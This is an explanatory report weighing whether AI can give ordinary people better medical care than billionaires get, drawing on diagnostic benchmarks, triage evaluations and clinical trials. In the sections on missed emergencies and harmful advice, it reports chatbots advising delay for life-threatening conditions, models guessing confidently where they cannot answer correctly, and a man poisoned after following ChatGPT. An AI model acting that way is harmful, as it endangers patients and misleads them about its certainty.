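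More spending doesn't reliably buy better health either. Finkelstein and Gentzkow (2026), in *Re-Examining Geographic Variation in Health and Health Care*, note that many studies have found that American regions with much higher health spending don't get correspondingly better results. But care can be decisive in an emergency. NBER's *Higher Health Spending Saves Lives* describes research that linked higher spending to a death rate 1.6 percentage points lower among heart emergency patients.

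The low estimates of how much health depends on care describe the medicine of their time, so better care could achieve more than they suggest. A cure for Alzheimer's disease, for example, would raise care's share. But the estimates do mean that Musk's claim could come true and the rich could still live longer than the poor, because better care would not by itself stop people from smoking.

### Matching the best care and exceeding it

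A machine could improve on a billionaire's care by doing reliably what the best doctors already do, or by treating diseases that no doctor can treat. For common conditions, the first is much closer to being achieved. Effective drugs for high blood pressure and diabetes already exist, and many are cheap. Care often fails for mundane reasons, such as a missed test or a prescription that nobody renews.

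Organized programs seem to prevent some of these failures. *Strong primary care and patients’ survival* reports on about 1.37 million German patients. After adjustment for age and other illnesses, those in programs for managing chronic disease had a death rate about 26 percent lower than the others. People who join such programs may already be more careful about their health, so the programs probably account for only part of the difference. The heart attack figures also suggest that care could improve without new drugs. If older patients in the richest counties had died at Norway's rate, there would have been 22 fewer deaths per 1,000 heart attacks, though some of that difference may come from how sick the patients were to begin with.

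However, more reliable care would mostly help other people catch up with the richest. If a billionaire already takes the right blood pressure pill and has a doctor monitoring the readings, a villager who gets the same pill and monitoring has equally good care, not the better care Musk predicts. A machine could exceed the billionaire's care by making fewer mistakes, and Musk's account of his failed neck operations suggests that even he would benefit. But a machine could do little to improve treatment that already works well.

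Even the richest patients can't get cures for some diseases. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, died of lymphoma in 2018 at 65. No amount of money can stop Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which destroys the nerves that control movement, though wealth can help a patient get an earlier diagnosis, a place in a trial and excellent nursing. Even in the richest American counties, about a third of people with colon cancer die of it within five years, though existing treatments could save some of them if the cancer were detected earlier. A successful new treatment for a disease that nobody can cure now would immediately give any patient who received it better care than a billionaire could buy in 2026.

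## Does AI diagnose and advise better than doctors in tests?

Musk's claim depends on AI having better medical judgment than doctors, and in tests it often does. Language models have diagnosed diseases from the facts of a case far more accurately than typical doctors, including in cases taken from real emergency room records. But most of the doctors in these tests were generalists working alone, while a billionaire like Musk can consult specialists. In other tests, a chatbot built for health questions advised waiting a day or two in cases where the patient could have died.

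### How the tests work

The simplest tests use multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. These are easy to grade, but they include the right answer in a list of options, which doctors don't get when they see a real patient. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) note in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* that models now score so well on such questions that researchers need harder tests to tell the models apart.

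A case vignette is a written patient case with a history, examination findings and usually some test results. The doctor or model writes a free-text answer, often with a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the diseases that could explain the facts. Doctors grade the answers, preferably without knowing who wrote them. Some of the hardest vignettes come from case conferences in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which researchers have used to test diagnostic software since the 1950s. But a vignette leaves out much of a doctor's work, because somebody has already questioned the patient, chosen the tests and removed the irrelevant details.

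Simulated consultations also test how well a doctor or model questions a patient, who is played by an actor. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test AMIE, a language model that Google built for medical conversations. In 159 scenarios, actors exchanged typed messages with AMIE and with one of 20 primary care doctors, without knowing which was which. AMIE diagnosed more accurately. Specialists who reviewed the conversations rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26. However, typing suits a language model better than a doctor, because most doctors are used to seeing and hearing their patients.

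Advice is harder to grade than a diagnosis, since a good reply can take many forms. OpenAI (2025) built its HealthBench test from 5,000 health conversations. With help from 262 doctors, it wrote criteria for what a reply in each conversation should contain, such as telling the user to call an ambulance. Another model checks each reply against the criteria. OpenAI's o3 model scored 60 percent, compared with 32 percent for the older GPT-4o. When doctors tried to improve on replies from the newest models of the time, their versions scored no better. A high score means that a reply contained what doctors wanted, but the test involved no real patients, and no one acted on the advice.

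### Microsoft's simulated patients

Microsoft's researchers turned 304 of the journal's case conferences, published between 2017 and 2025, into simulated patients for a player, either a doctor or a model, to diagnose. Each case begins with two or three sentences about the patient and the main complaint. The player can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case file and reveals only what the player asks for. If the player orders a test that the real patient never had, the gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the rest of the case, because answering "not available" would hint that the player was on the wrong track. Doctors reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and flagged eight as possible problems.

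Another model compares the player's diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. Four or five points count as correct, because a diagnosis that close would lead to much the same treatment. The software also adds up a bill of $300 per visit plus a large American health system's price for each test, because otherwise a model could do well by ordering every available test.

Microsoft built MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator) to play this game. It makes a single language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another picks up to three tests that would best tell them apart. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and a fifth checks the panel's work for errors.

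In one case, a patient in the hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 settled on a bad reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis for $3,431. With the panel, o3 asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, the simulated patient admitted drinking it, and o3 reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

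In 2025, MAI-DxO running on o3 diagnosed about 80 percent of the cases correctly at roughly $2,400 per case, and 85.5 percent at about $7,200. Nori and colleagues also recruited 21 American and British doctors with a median of 12 years' experience. The doctors averaged 20 percent, and the best reached 41 percent. But 17 worked in primary care and the other four were hospital generalists. They spent about 12 minutes on each case and weren't allowed to look anything up, partly because the answers were online.

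Memorizing published cases during training can't explain much of MAI-DxO's score. It did about as well on the 56 newest cases, most of which came out after the models' training data ended, as it did on the older ones. The doctors worked only on those 56 cases.

*Science* published an updated version of the test on October 22, 2026. This time some of the doctors could use textbooks and online references, and they scored 36 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Doctors without references scored 22 percent, and MAI-DxO scored 83 percent. The ban on looking things up therefore accounted for less than a quarter of the gap between the doctors and MAI-DxO.

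Microsoft also added a set of more typical emergency cases, on which MAI-DxO scored 80 percent and the doctors 47 percent. They came from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of emergency department records, according to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026). There were 325 of them, according to 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology outlet that also gives the costs for the hard cases:

| Who diagnosed the hard cases | Correct | Average cost per case |
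|---|---|---|
| Doctors with references | 36% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| GPT-5 with MAI-DxO | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |

Almost all of that money would go to visits and tests, since running the model cost only about 15 cents per case in the 2025 version. If the estimates hold up in hospitals, the cheap configuration would cost less than half as much as the doctors and be right more than twice as often. That would help Musk's case for care that everyone can afford, although even $2,241 is far more than many countries spend on a person's health in a year.

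Most of the system's accuracy comes from the underlying model. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scored about 85 percent on the emergency cases with or without the panel (Сизов, 2026, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*). This suggests that medicine can benefit from general progress in AI without a special system for each task. On the hard cases, though, the panel raised the model's score from 72 percent to almost 87 percent. Newer models also don't always do better, since GPT-5.5 without the panel did worse on the hard cases than GPT-5 had.

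### Records from a real emergency room

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's o1 model with doctors on the records of randomly chosen emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *Science* published the peer-reviewed version in April 2026 under a title without the word "superhuman".

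The researchers took 79 cases and looked at each patient's record as it stood at three points. The first was triage, when staff know very little and decide how urgently the patient needs attention. The second was after an emergency doctor had examined the patient, and the third was on admission to a ward or intensive care, with more information available each time. At each point, o1 and two experienced doctors listed the most likely diagnoses. Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing who had written them. When asked to guess whether a human or a machine had written a list, the graders said more than 80 percent of the time that they couldn't tell.

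The table gives the share of cases in which each list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Stage of the visit | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Emergency doctor's evaluation | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

At triage, o1 got nine more cases right than the better of the two doctors. By the time patients were admitted, its lead was only three cases, which could easily be luck. The published version covers 76 patients. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model scored 67 percent in that version and physicians 55 percent, close to the earlier triage figures.

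Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that his big conclusion was that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department" (*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026). That is a real advance on tidy vignettes. However, two doctors are a tiny sample of the profession, and both specialized in internal medicine rather than emergency medicine (Fortune, 2026). They also had to work from the written record, so they couldn't notice unrecorded signs that a doctor at the bedside could see, such as a patient looking gray and sweating.

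The same research team tested o1-preview, an early version of o1, in five experiments with vignettes. The model's lead over doctors varied a lot from task to task. On 20 teaching cases, each divided into four stages, graders gave its written reasoning a perfect score 78 times out of 80. Senior doctors had earned a perfect score 28 times and doctors in training 16 times. But the model was not significantly better than the doctors at including the diseases that a doctor must not miss in its first list of possible diagnoses, so there was no clear sign that it was safer.

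On five cases about what to do next for a patient, o1-preview had a median score of 86 percent. Doctors with ordinary resources such as a search engine scored 34 percent, and doctors who could consult the older model GPT-4 scored 41 percent, about the same as GPT-4 alone. Experts wrote scoring rules that gave points for each thing a good answer should mention, so long, thorough answers had an advantage. Doctors who volunteer for a study may not write down everything they would do for their own patients.

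All of these results are for old models. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, 16 months before the *Science* paper appeared, and has replaced it several times since. Peer review takes so long that published results will usually understate how well current models can do on such cases.

### Missed emergencies and confident guesses

Patients at home often need to know how soon to see a doctor more than they need a diagnosis. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. In February, researchers at Mount Sinai's medical school in New York published the first independent safety evaluation of it, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

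The researchers wrote 60 cases from 21 areas of medicine. Three doctors decided how urgent each one was, using guidelines from 56 medical societies, according to TechBriefly (2026). The team then presented each case in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race, gender or access to insurance, for a total of 960 conversations.

ChatGPT Health gave advice that wasn't urgent enough in 52 percent of the true emergencies, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians article *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. The tool also treated 65 percent of the non-urgent cases as more urgent than they were, but it did well on the cases in between. In TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* (2026), Isaac Kohane of Harvard said that language models are least safe "at the clinical extremes".

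The chatbot both misses emergencies and sends people with minor complaints to the emergency room, which is harder to fix than either mistake alone. OpenAI could make it more cautious so that it misses fewer emergencies, but it would then send even more people to the emergency room unnecessarily, lengthening the wait for everyone else.

ChatGPT Health recognized textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*. It did worse when the danger was less obvious, recommending an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours for patients with diabetic ketoacidosis (a buildup of acid in the blood of someone with diabetes) and for patients whose breathing was about to fail. Medical Economics reported that the chatbot's explanations sometimes mentioned the warning signs even as it advised waiting. In those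 cases, teaching it more medicine might not have prevented those mistakes.

The 52 percent figure doesn't show how the chatbot compares with doctors, because the three doctors set the standard and didn't take the test. A tired doctor answering the phone at night would also misjudge some of these cases. The researchers also deliberately chose difficult cases, so the chatbot's error rate among its ordinary users could be much lower. And OpenAI may have improved the product since February. Still, bad advice is most harmful to patients like these, and people ask a chatbot such questions before any doctor is involved.

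Language models can also depend too much on a question's format. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi et al., 2025) replaced the right option in exam questions with "None of the other answers", which then became the right choice. A model that had worked out the answer should still have chosen correctly, but accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points for the least affected of six models and by 38 for the most affected. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and those designed to reason at length lost the least accuracy, so newer models may cope better with such changes.

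Models, like doctors, do worse when information is missing. In the Boston records, o1 was right about a sixth less often at triage than at admission, when the record was fuller.

A good doctor admits not knowing something, and AI models differ widely in how often they do the same. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and lets them decline to answer. It reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, guessed on 59 percent of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. In late October the rate was 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. The test covers general knowledge, so the rates could be different for medical questions.

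A model with a high guessing rate can still give few wrong answers. A model that could correctly answer 95 out of 100 questions and guessed on 59 percent of the rest would give about three wrong answers. A model that could correctly answer only 60 and guessed on 4 percent of the rest would give one or two, but would leave 38 unanswered. The second model is probably safer for a patient who can ask a doctor instead, but someone with no doctor to ask might reasonably prefer the first.

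### From a right answer to good care

Microsoft's hard cases include no healthy people and nobody with a harmless complaint. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore couldn't measure false alarms, which also make whole-body scans risky for people who feel well.

Suppose 1 in 100 people has a disease, and a test catches 90 percent of cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy people. Among 10,000 people, the test flags 90 of the 100 who have the disease and 495 of the 9,900 who don't. Only 90 of the 585 people it flags, or about 15 percent, have the disease.

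If p is the share of people who have the disease, s the share of cases the test catches and f the share of healthy people it wrongly flags, the chance that a flagged person is sick is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f). If half the people tested were sick, about 95 percent of those flagged by the same test would be sick. If only 1 in 100 were sick, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to 0.9 percent for even half of those flagged to be sick. So a system that does very well on hospital patients could frighten a lot of healthy people if everyone used it at home.

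Doctors deal with this problem by testing again. If all 585 flagged people took a second test that was equally accurate and whose errors were independent of the first test's, it would flag 81 of the sick people and about 25 of the healthy ones. About 77 percent of those flagged twice would have the disease. But the two rounds of testing would miss 19 of the original 100 sick people, and every extra test costs money and can have risks.

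The model o1-preview was less impressive at estimating the probability of disease than at some other tasks. Brodeur and colleagues gave it five primary care cases that 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants had also answered, and asked how likely a disease was before and after a test. The model did about as well as GPT-4, and stood out only on a question about stress tests for heart disease.

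Peter Brodeur told eWeek, in *OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, that a model might name the right disease but also suggest unnecessary tests that could harm the patient. Microsoft's tally of test costs in dollars discourages needless tests, but it doesn't include pain, radiation or the weeks a patient may spend waiting for a result.

The published cases are unusual in other ways. In one, a patient had weak legs, frequent falls, bruises, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 alone investigated nerve disease. MAI-DxO connected the symptoms with an old stomach bypass and a diet low in fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and found scurvy, according to 字母榜. The reasoning was good, but very few people with weak legs have scurvy, and a doctor who suspected it in all of them would order many unnecessary tests. The emergency cases are a better guide to everyday medicine,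 and the doctors did relatively better on them.

The simulated patients are also unusually helpful. The gatekeeper answers in clinical language and can draw on the whole case file, while real patients forget things. Some real patients also need a physical examination, which a language model can't give.

The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) argues that doctors are still better than AI at weighing treatment options. The o1-preview scores on choosing next steps suggest otherwise, but they come from only five cases. Treatment also depends on what the patient wants. One 80-year-old with cancer may accept months of chemotherapy for a small chance of living longer, while another may prefer to stay at home, and there is no published right answer to grade either choice against.

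### Typical doctors and the best doctors

AI already diagnoses written cases better than typical generalists working alone. It has done so on both rare, puzzling cases and ordinary emergencies, and on the puzzling cases it still did better when doctors could look things up. This matters most for people who would otherwise see a hurried generalist or no doctor at all.

None of these studies tested a model against the leading specialists that Musk can hire. EconoTimes notes that Microsoft compared MAI-DxO with individual physicians and left out the specialist teams to which hospitals normally send hard cases. The choice of doctor seems to matter a lot, since the best of the 21 generalists in 2025 scored twice the average. GPT-4o, already an old model by then, still beat that doctor at a lower cost.

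Nori and colleagues ask whether an AI should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital. No single doctor could master every specialty in the journal's cases, so a model with broad knowledge has an advantage over any individual. The published cases can't show whether a model is better than a hospital, because the doctors involved eventually found the answer to each one, sometimes after weeks of tests. A fairer test would give new cases to a model and a team of leading specialists before anyone knew the answers, with the same information and budget, and then wait to see which was right.

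Microsoft would need a comparison of that kind to show that it has met its own goal. It announced its October results under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). According to Сизов, it defines medical superintelligence as surpassing the strongest human-led health systems in reasoning and coordination at every stage of care, which is close to the standard Musk set at the White House. The company plans a study at Beth Israel in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO while receiving normal care, including from specialists, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors'. Microsoft hasn't given a start date.

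## Are patients better off when AI is used in real care?

A correct answer from an AI helps a patient only if someone asks the AI and gives it the facts it needs, the patient or doctor believes the answer and acts on it, and the patient gets a treatment that works. Suppose people supply the necessary facts in 80 percent of cases, the AI is then right 95 percent of the time, people follow 70 percent of its correct advice, and the treatment works for 80 percent of those who follow it. All four steps succeed in about 43 percent of cases, and an AI that was always right would raise that only to 45 percent. The patient also gains nothing from the AI if the doctor would have reached the same answer alone.

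Researchers have tried AI on real patients in breast screening, colonoscopy, heart care and ordinary clinics. It has clearly helped doctors find more disease, especially in medical images. There is much less evidence that patients live longer or recover more often.

### Breast screening in Sweden

A Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms (breast X-rays) read with or without help from AI. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for cancer risk and marked suspicious spots. Two radiologists then read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read the rest.

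The radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.0 when they didn't, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses. They also had 44 percent less reading to do with AI. An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women found a false-alarm rate of 1.5 percent in both groups.

Some of the extra tumors may be harmless, as many were in the South Korean thyroid scans, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening but before the next one. The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women and the other group had 1.76. That is 12 percent fewer, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The researchers aimed to show that AI did not make this rate meaningfully worse, and they succeeded. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer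 screening* says "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is a slightly stronger claim than the results support.

Screening with AI caught 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer appeared before the next screening. This suggests that most of the extra cancers would probably not have appeared in that interval. Some would have appeared later, when they might have been harder to treat, and some might never have done any harm.

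AI also raised the sensitivity of screening, or the share of cancers that it catches, from 73.8 to 80.5 percent. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the number of interval cancers, so finding a harmless tumor raises it as much as finding a deadly one. An expert panel argues in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that finding the extra cancers was mostly a real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Invasive tumors are more likely to cause harm than those still confined to the milk ducts. But some small tumors would never spread, so their size alone doesn't show whether finding them helped patients.

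None of the MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The trial's final paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), concludes only that health services may consider adopting the method. The trial is still some of the best evidence for Musk's claim, because the women in the comparison group already had two specialists reading their mammograms, and a rich patient could add only more readers. The AI group did at least as well, though most of its women had one radiologist and a computer.

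AI has also helped doctors find adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies. In a randomized trial with 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8 percent of patients when software highlighted possible growths on the screen, and in 40.4 percent when it didn't. Most of the additional growths were less than a centimeter across. In another trial, with 1,058 patients, the rates were 29.1 percent with AI and 20.3 percent without it. Neither trial followed patients long enough to show whether fewer of those examined with AI got bowel cancer.

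In all of these trials a doctor made the final decision, but software can do some screening without one. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, an autonomous system detected 87.2 percent of cases of a common eye disease and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of the people without it. This system is closer to what Musk has in mind, though it does a single task with a yes-or-no answer.

### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

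Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a one-year internship. In 2025, Penda gave some of its clinical officers AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a patient's electronic record while the clinical officer is filling it in. A green checkmark means that the model found no problem, and a yellow bell means that it has advice, which the clinical officer can open or ignore. A red warning pops up for serious problems. The clinical officer must acknowledge it before continuing but can still overrule it.

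*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinical officers with and without the AI Consult tool. The study had 108 doctors grade 5,666 of the visit records without knowing which group each came from. Clinical officers with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. This amounted to about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

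Among patients who answered a follow-up call eight days after their visits, 3.8 percent of the AI group and 4.3 percent of the other group said they weren't feeling better. That difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than four in ten patients answered the call. OpenAI paid for the study, helped analyze it and chose the doctors who graded the records.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a second study from the summer of 2026, used patients' outcomes as its main measure. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days, for example because the patient died or still had symptoms. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 in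 the other group (2.0 percent).

However, those raw numbers are slightly biased against the AI, because the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, and another had 90 and 585. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinical officer, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI. The uncertainty range is from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, so the AI may have made no difference. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports a "23% decrease in treatment failures" without mentioning that this is an adjusted estimate, or that the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI.

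The researchers estimate that AI Consult prevented five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, but the true effect could be anything from 13 fewer failures to one more. Most people who visit a clinic with a cough or a fever get better whatever the clinician does, so even a useful tool has few failures to prevent. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

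The tool did improve the decisions that clinical officers recorded. Six Kenyan family doctors graded 2,000 of the records, and the odds that they considered the diagnosis appropriate were 74 percent higher with AI, while the odds for the treatment plan were 71 percent higher. Much of this improvement seems not to have reached patients. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered about 92 percent of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. But clinical officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5 percent of those cases, followed part of it in 57.3 percent and ignored it in the rest. The experts thought most of these decisions were unjustified.

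Many patients also went without treatment after a correct diagnosis. In the AI group, 132 people learned that they had high blood pressure, but only 23 of them started treatment. In the group without AI, 36 of 153 did. Clinical officers classified 1,447 people in the AI group as at risk of diabetes, and 74 of them got a test. The study doesn't establish why, but a more accurate model would not have helped these patients much.

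Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a case in which every step worked. She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever had a cold until a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope and sent him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The boy is now taking medicine and may need surgery. A study that tracks outcomes for only 14 days would miss much of the benefit to a child like him, which would come months or years later.

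AI Consult cost about 4 cents per patient to run, and patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics. Such a tool may help more at clinics with lower standards than Penda's, because they have more mistakes to prevent. Penda already audited its clinicians regularly, and an older system of automatic reminders had helped raise their compliance with national guidelines from 40 percent to over 90 percent.

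### Why good advice goes unused

Doctors, too, can fail to benefit from an AI that outperforms them. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 American doctors worked on difficult written cases, and half of them could consult GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent for doctors with GPT-4 and 74 percent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The doctors would have scored higher by copying its answers, but they couldn't have known that at the time.

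Sánchez suggests that AI helps more when its output is easy to check. A radiologist can look at a marked spot on a mammogram and decide within seconds whether it is suspicious. A doctor checking a diagnosis has to do much of the reasoning needed to make one independently. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it is consistent with AI getting better results with images than with advice.

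Penda's clinical officers used more of the tool's good advice after managers persistently encouraged them to. Korom and colleagues report that in the first month, clinical officers with the tool left serious problems uncorrected almost as often as those without it. The tool also ran for the second group, but its output was hidden so that Penda could compare the two. Penda then coached its clinical officers, chose respected colleagues to promote the tool, and showed each person how often they left red warnings unresolved. That rate fell substantially. Engineers also had to speed up the software, because clinical officers were moving on before its advice appeared.

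Musk describes care in which AI treats patients by itself, so there would be no doctors to ignore its advice. But nobody would catch the few percent of its warnings that are wrong, and patients can also ignore good advice.

### When people ask a chatbot directly

By early 2026, ChatGPT alone was receiving more than 40 million health questions a day, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. In November, Apple launched its own health chatbot as part of a research study, according to ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026).

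Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested in a randomized study whether chatbots help the public make better medical decisions. They recruited nearly 1,300 people online and gave them scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out. Some participants consulted one of three language models: GPT-4o, Command R+ or Llama 3. The others used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine. Everyone then had to name possible conditions and choose what to do next, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor.

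When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified the condition about 95 percent of the time. People using the same models identified it less than 35 percent of the time, while people without a chatbot did so more than 40 percent of the time. The models alone chose the right next step in about 56 percent of cases. People using them chose it in 44 percent, which was no better than people without a chatbot.

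The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) lists three reasons for the poor results. People often didn't know which facts to give the model, small changes in wording produced very different answers, and the replies mixed good advice with bad. In one scenario, the patient had bleeding around the brain, which can be fatal without urgent treatment. One participant told GPT-4o that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and it correctly told them to get help immediately. Another described the same symptoms but called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested resting in a dark room.

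StatsChat's *Medical chatbots* (2026) points out that the participants were only pretending to be ill. Someone with a real headache knows whether it came on suddenly and has more reason to keep asking questions. But a frightened or confused patient might describe it even less clearly.

The models dated from 2024, and researchers have since tested newer ones, but without human users. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), researchers asked GPT-5.2 and recent versions of Claude and Gemini how urgently a patient needed care. Five models were right 70.1 percent of the time when the question was in natural language, and 63.6 percent when they had to answer in a fixed format. GPT-5.3 Instant, which the researchers added later, scored 81.5 and 72.9 percent. Newer models therefore don't seem to do worse in ordinary conversation. But the researchers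 wrote the messages themselves, and at least one message included a full set of laboratory results, which few people at home could supply.

A chatbot could make up for incomplete descriptions by asking better questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and talking with the patient matched their final diagnosis. A chatbot that questioned patients as well as those doctors did could avoid many of the failures that Bean and colleagues saw.

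Google has tried this with AMIE, its model for medical conversations, which had done well with actors. In a study published in *The Lancet* in October 2026, AMIE took the medical histories of 98 real patients at a primary care clinic, according to *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). Doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six, according to *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026). The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the patients did better than they would have with a doctor alone. It was also too small to rule out rare dangers. If 3 percent of such conversations were unsafe enough to stop, a sample of 98 would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of including none.

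In psychotherapy, the conversation is the treatment, so a good chatbot can help without anyone prescribing a drug or booking a scan. Researchers at Dartmouth College found that a chatbot built for therapy reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders more than being on a waiting list did, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). A waiting list is a weak comparison, since some people improve just because they are getting attention. A later trial used a stronger comparison and found that university students in distress were less anxious after 12 weeks with a chatbot than after in-person group therapy, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). The researchers still thought the chatbot would probably work best alongside other care or as an early step, as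 Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reports.

In a longer study, new and expectant mothers who had access to a chatbot for a year were no less anxious or depressed than others (Yesil, 2026, *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*). The 12-week trial was too short to show whether its benefits last, and we can't tell from this study either, because it involved a different chatbot and different people.

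### Harmful advice and lost skills

Some people have been hurt by following a chatbot's advice. In 2025, doctors in Seattle described a 60-year-old man who had replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He became paranoid, began to hallucinate and spent three weeks in the hospital with bromide poisoning. The doctors never saw his conversation with the chatbot, so they couldn't tell exactly what it had advised.

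ECRI, a nonprofit that works on patient safety, named medical use of chatbots the biggest health technology hazard of 2026. According to Science News, it cited wrong diagnoses, recommendations of dangerous products and invented body parts. Nobody knows how often such advice leads to injury. With 40 million questions a day, even one injury per million answers would mean 40 injuries a day. But doctors are much more likely to write up a poisoning than a patient who got to the hospital in time because of a chatbot's advice, so we can't tell from case reports whether chatbots do more harm than good.

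Wrong advice can also mislead doctors. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main test wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the rate fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. Real screening software makes far fewer mistakes, and no patient's health was at stake, so the effect in hospitals is probably smaller. In another experiment, the same wrong advice misled doctors about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI.

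Hospitals can use a bad system for a long time without noticing. Hundreds of American hospitals used software from the company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone independent had tested it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false alarms. A doctor who sees one alert at a time can't easily work out such figures. This software was much simpler than today's language models, but failures could go unnoticed in any system whose results nobody tracks.

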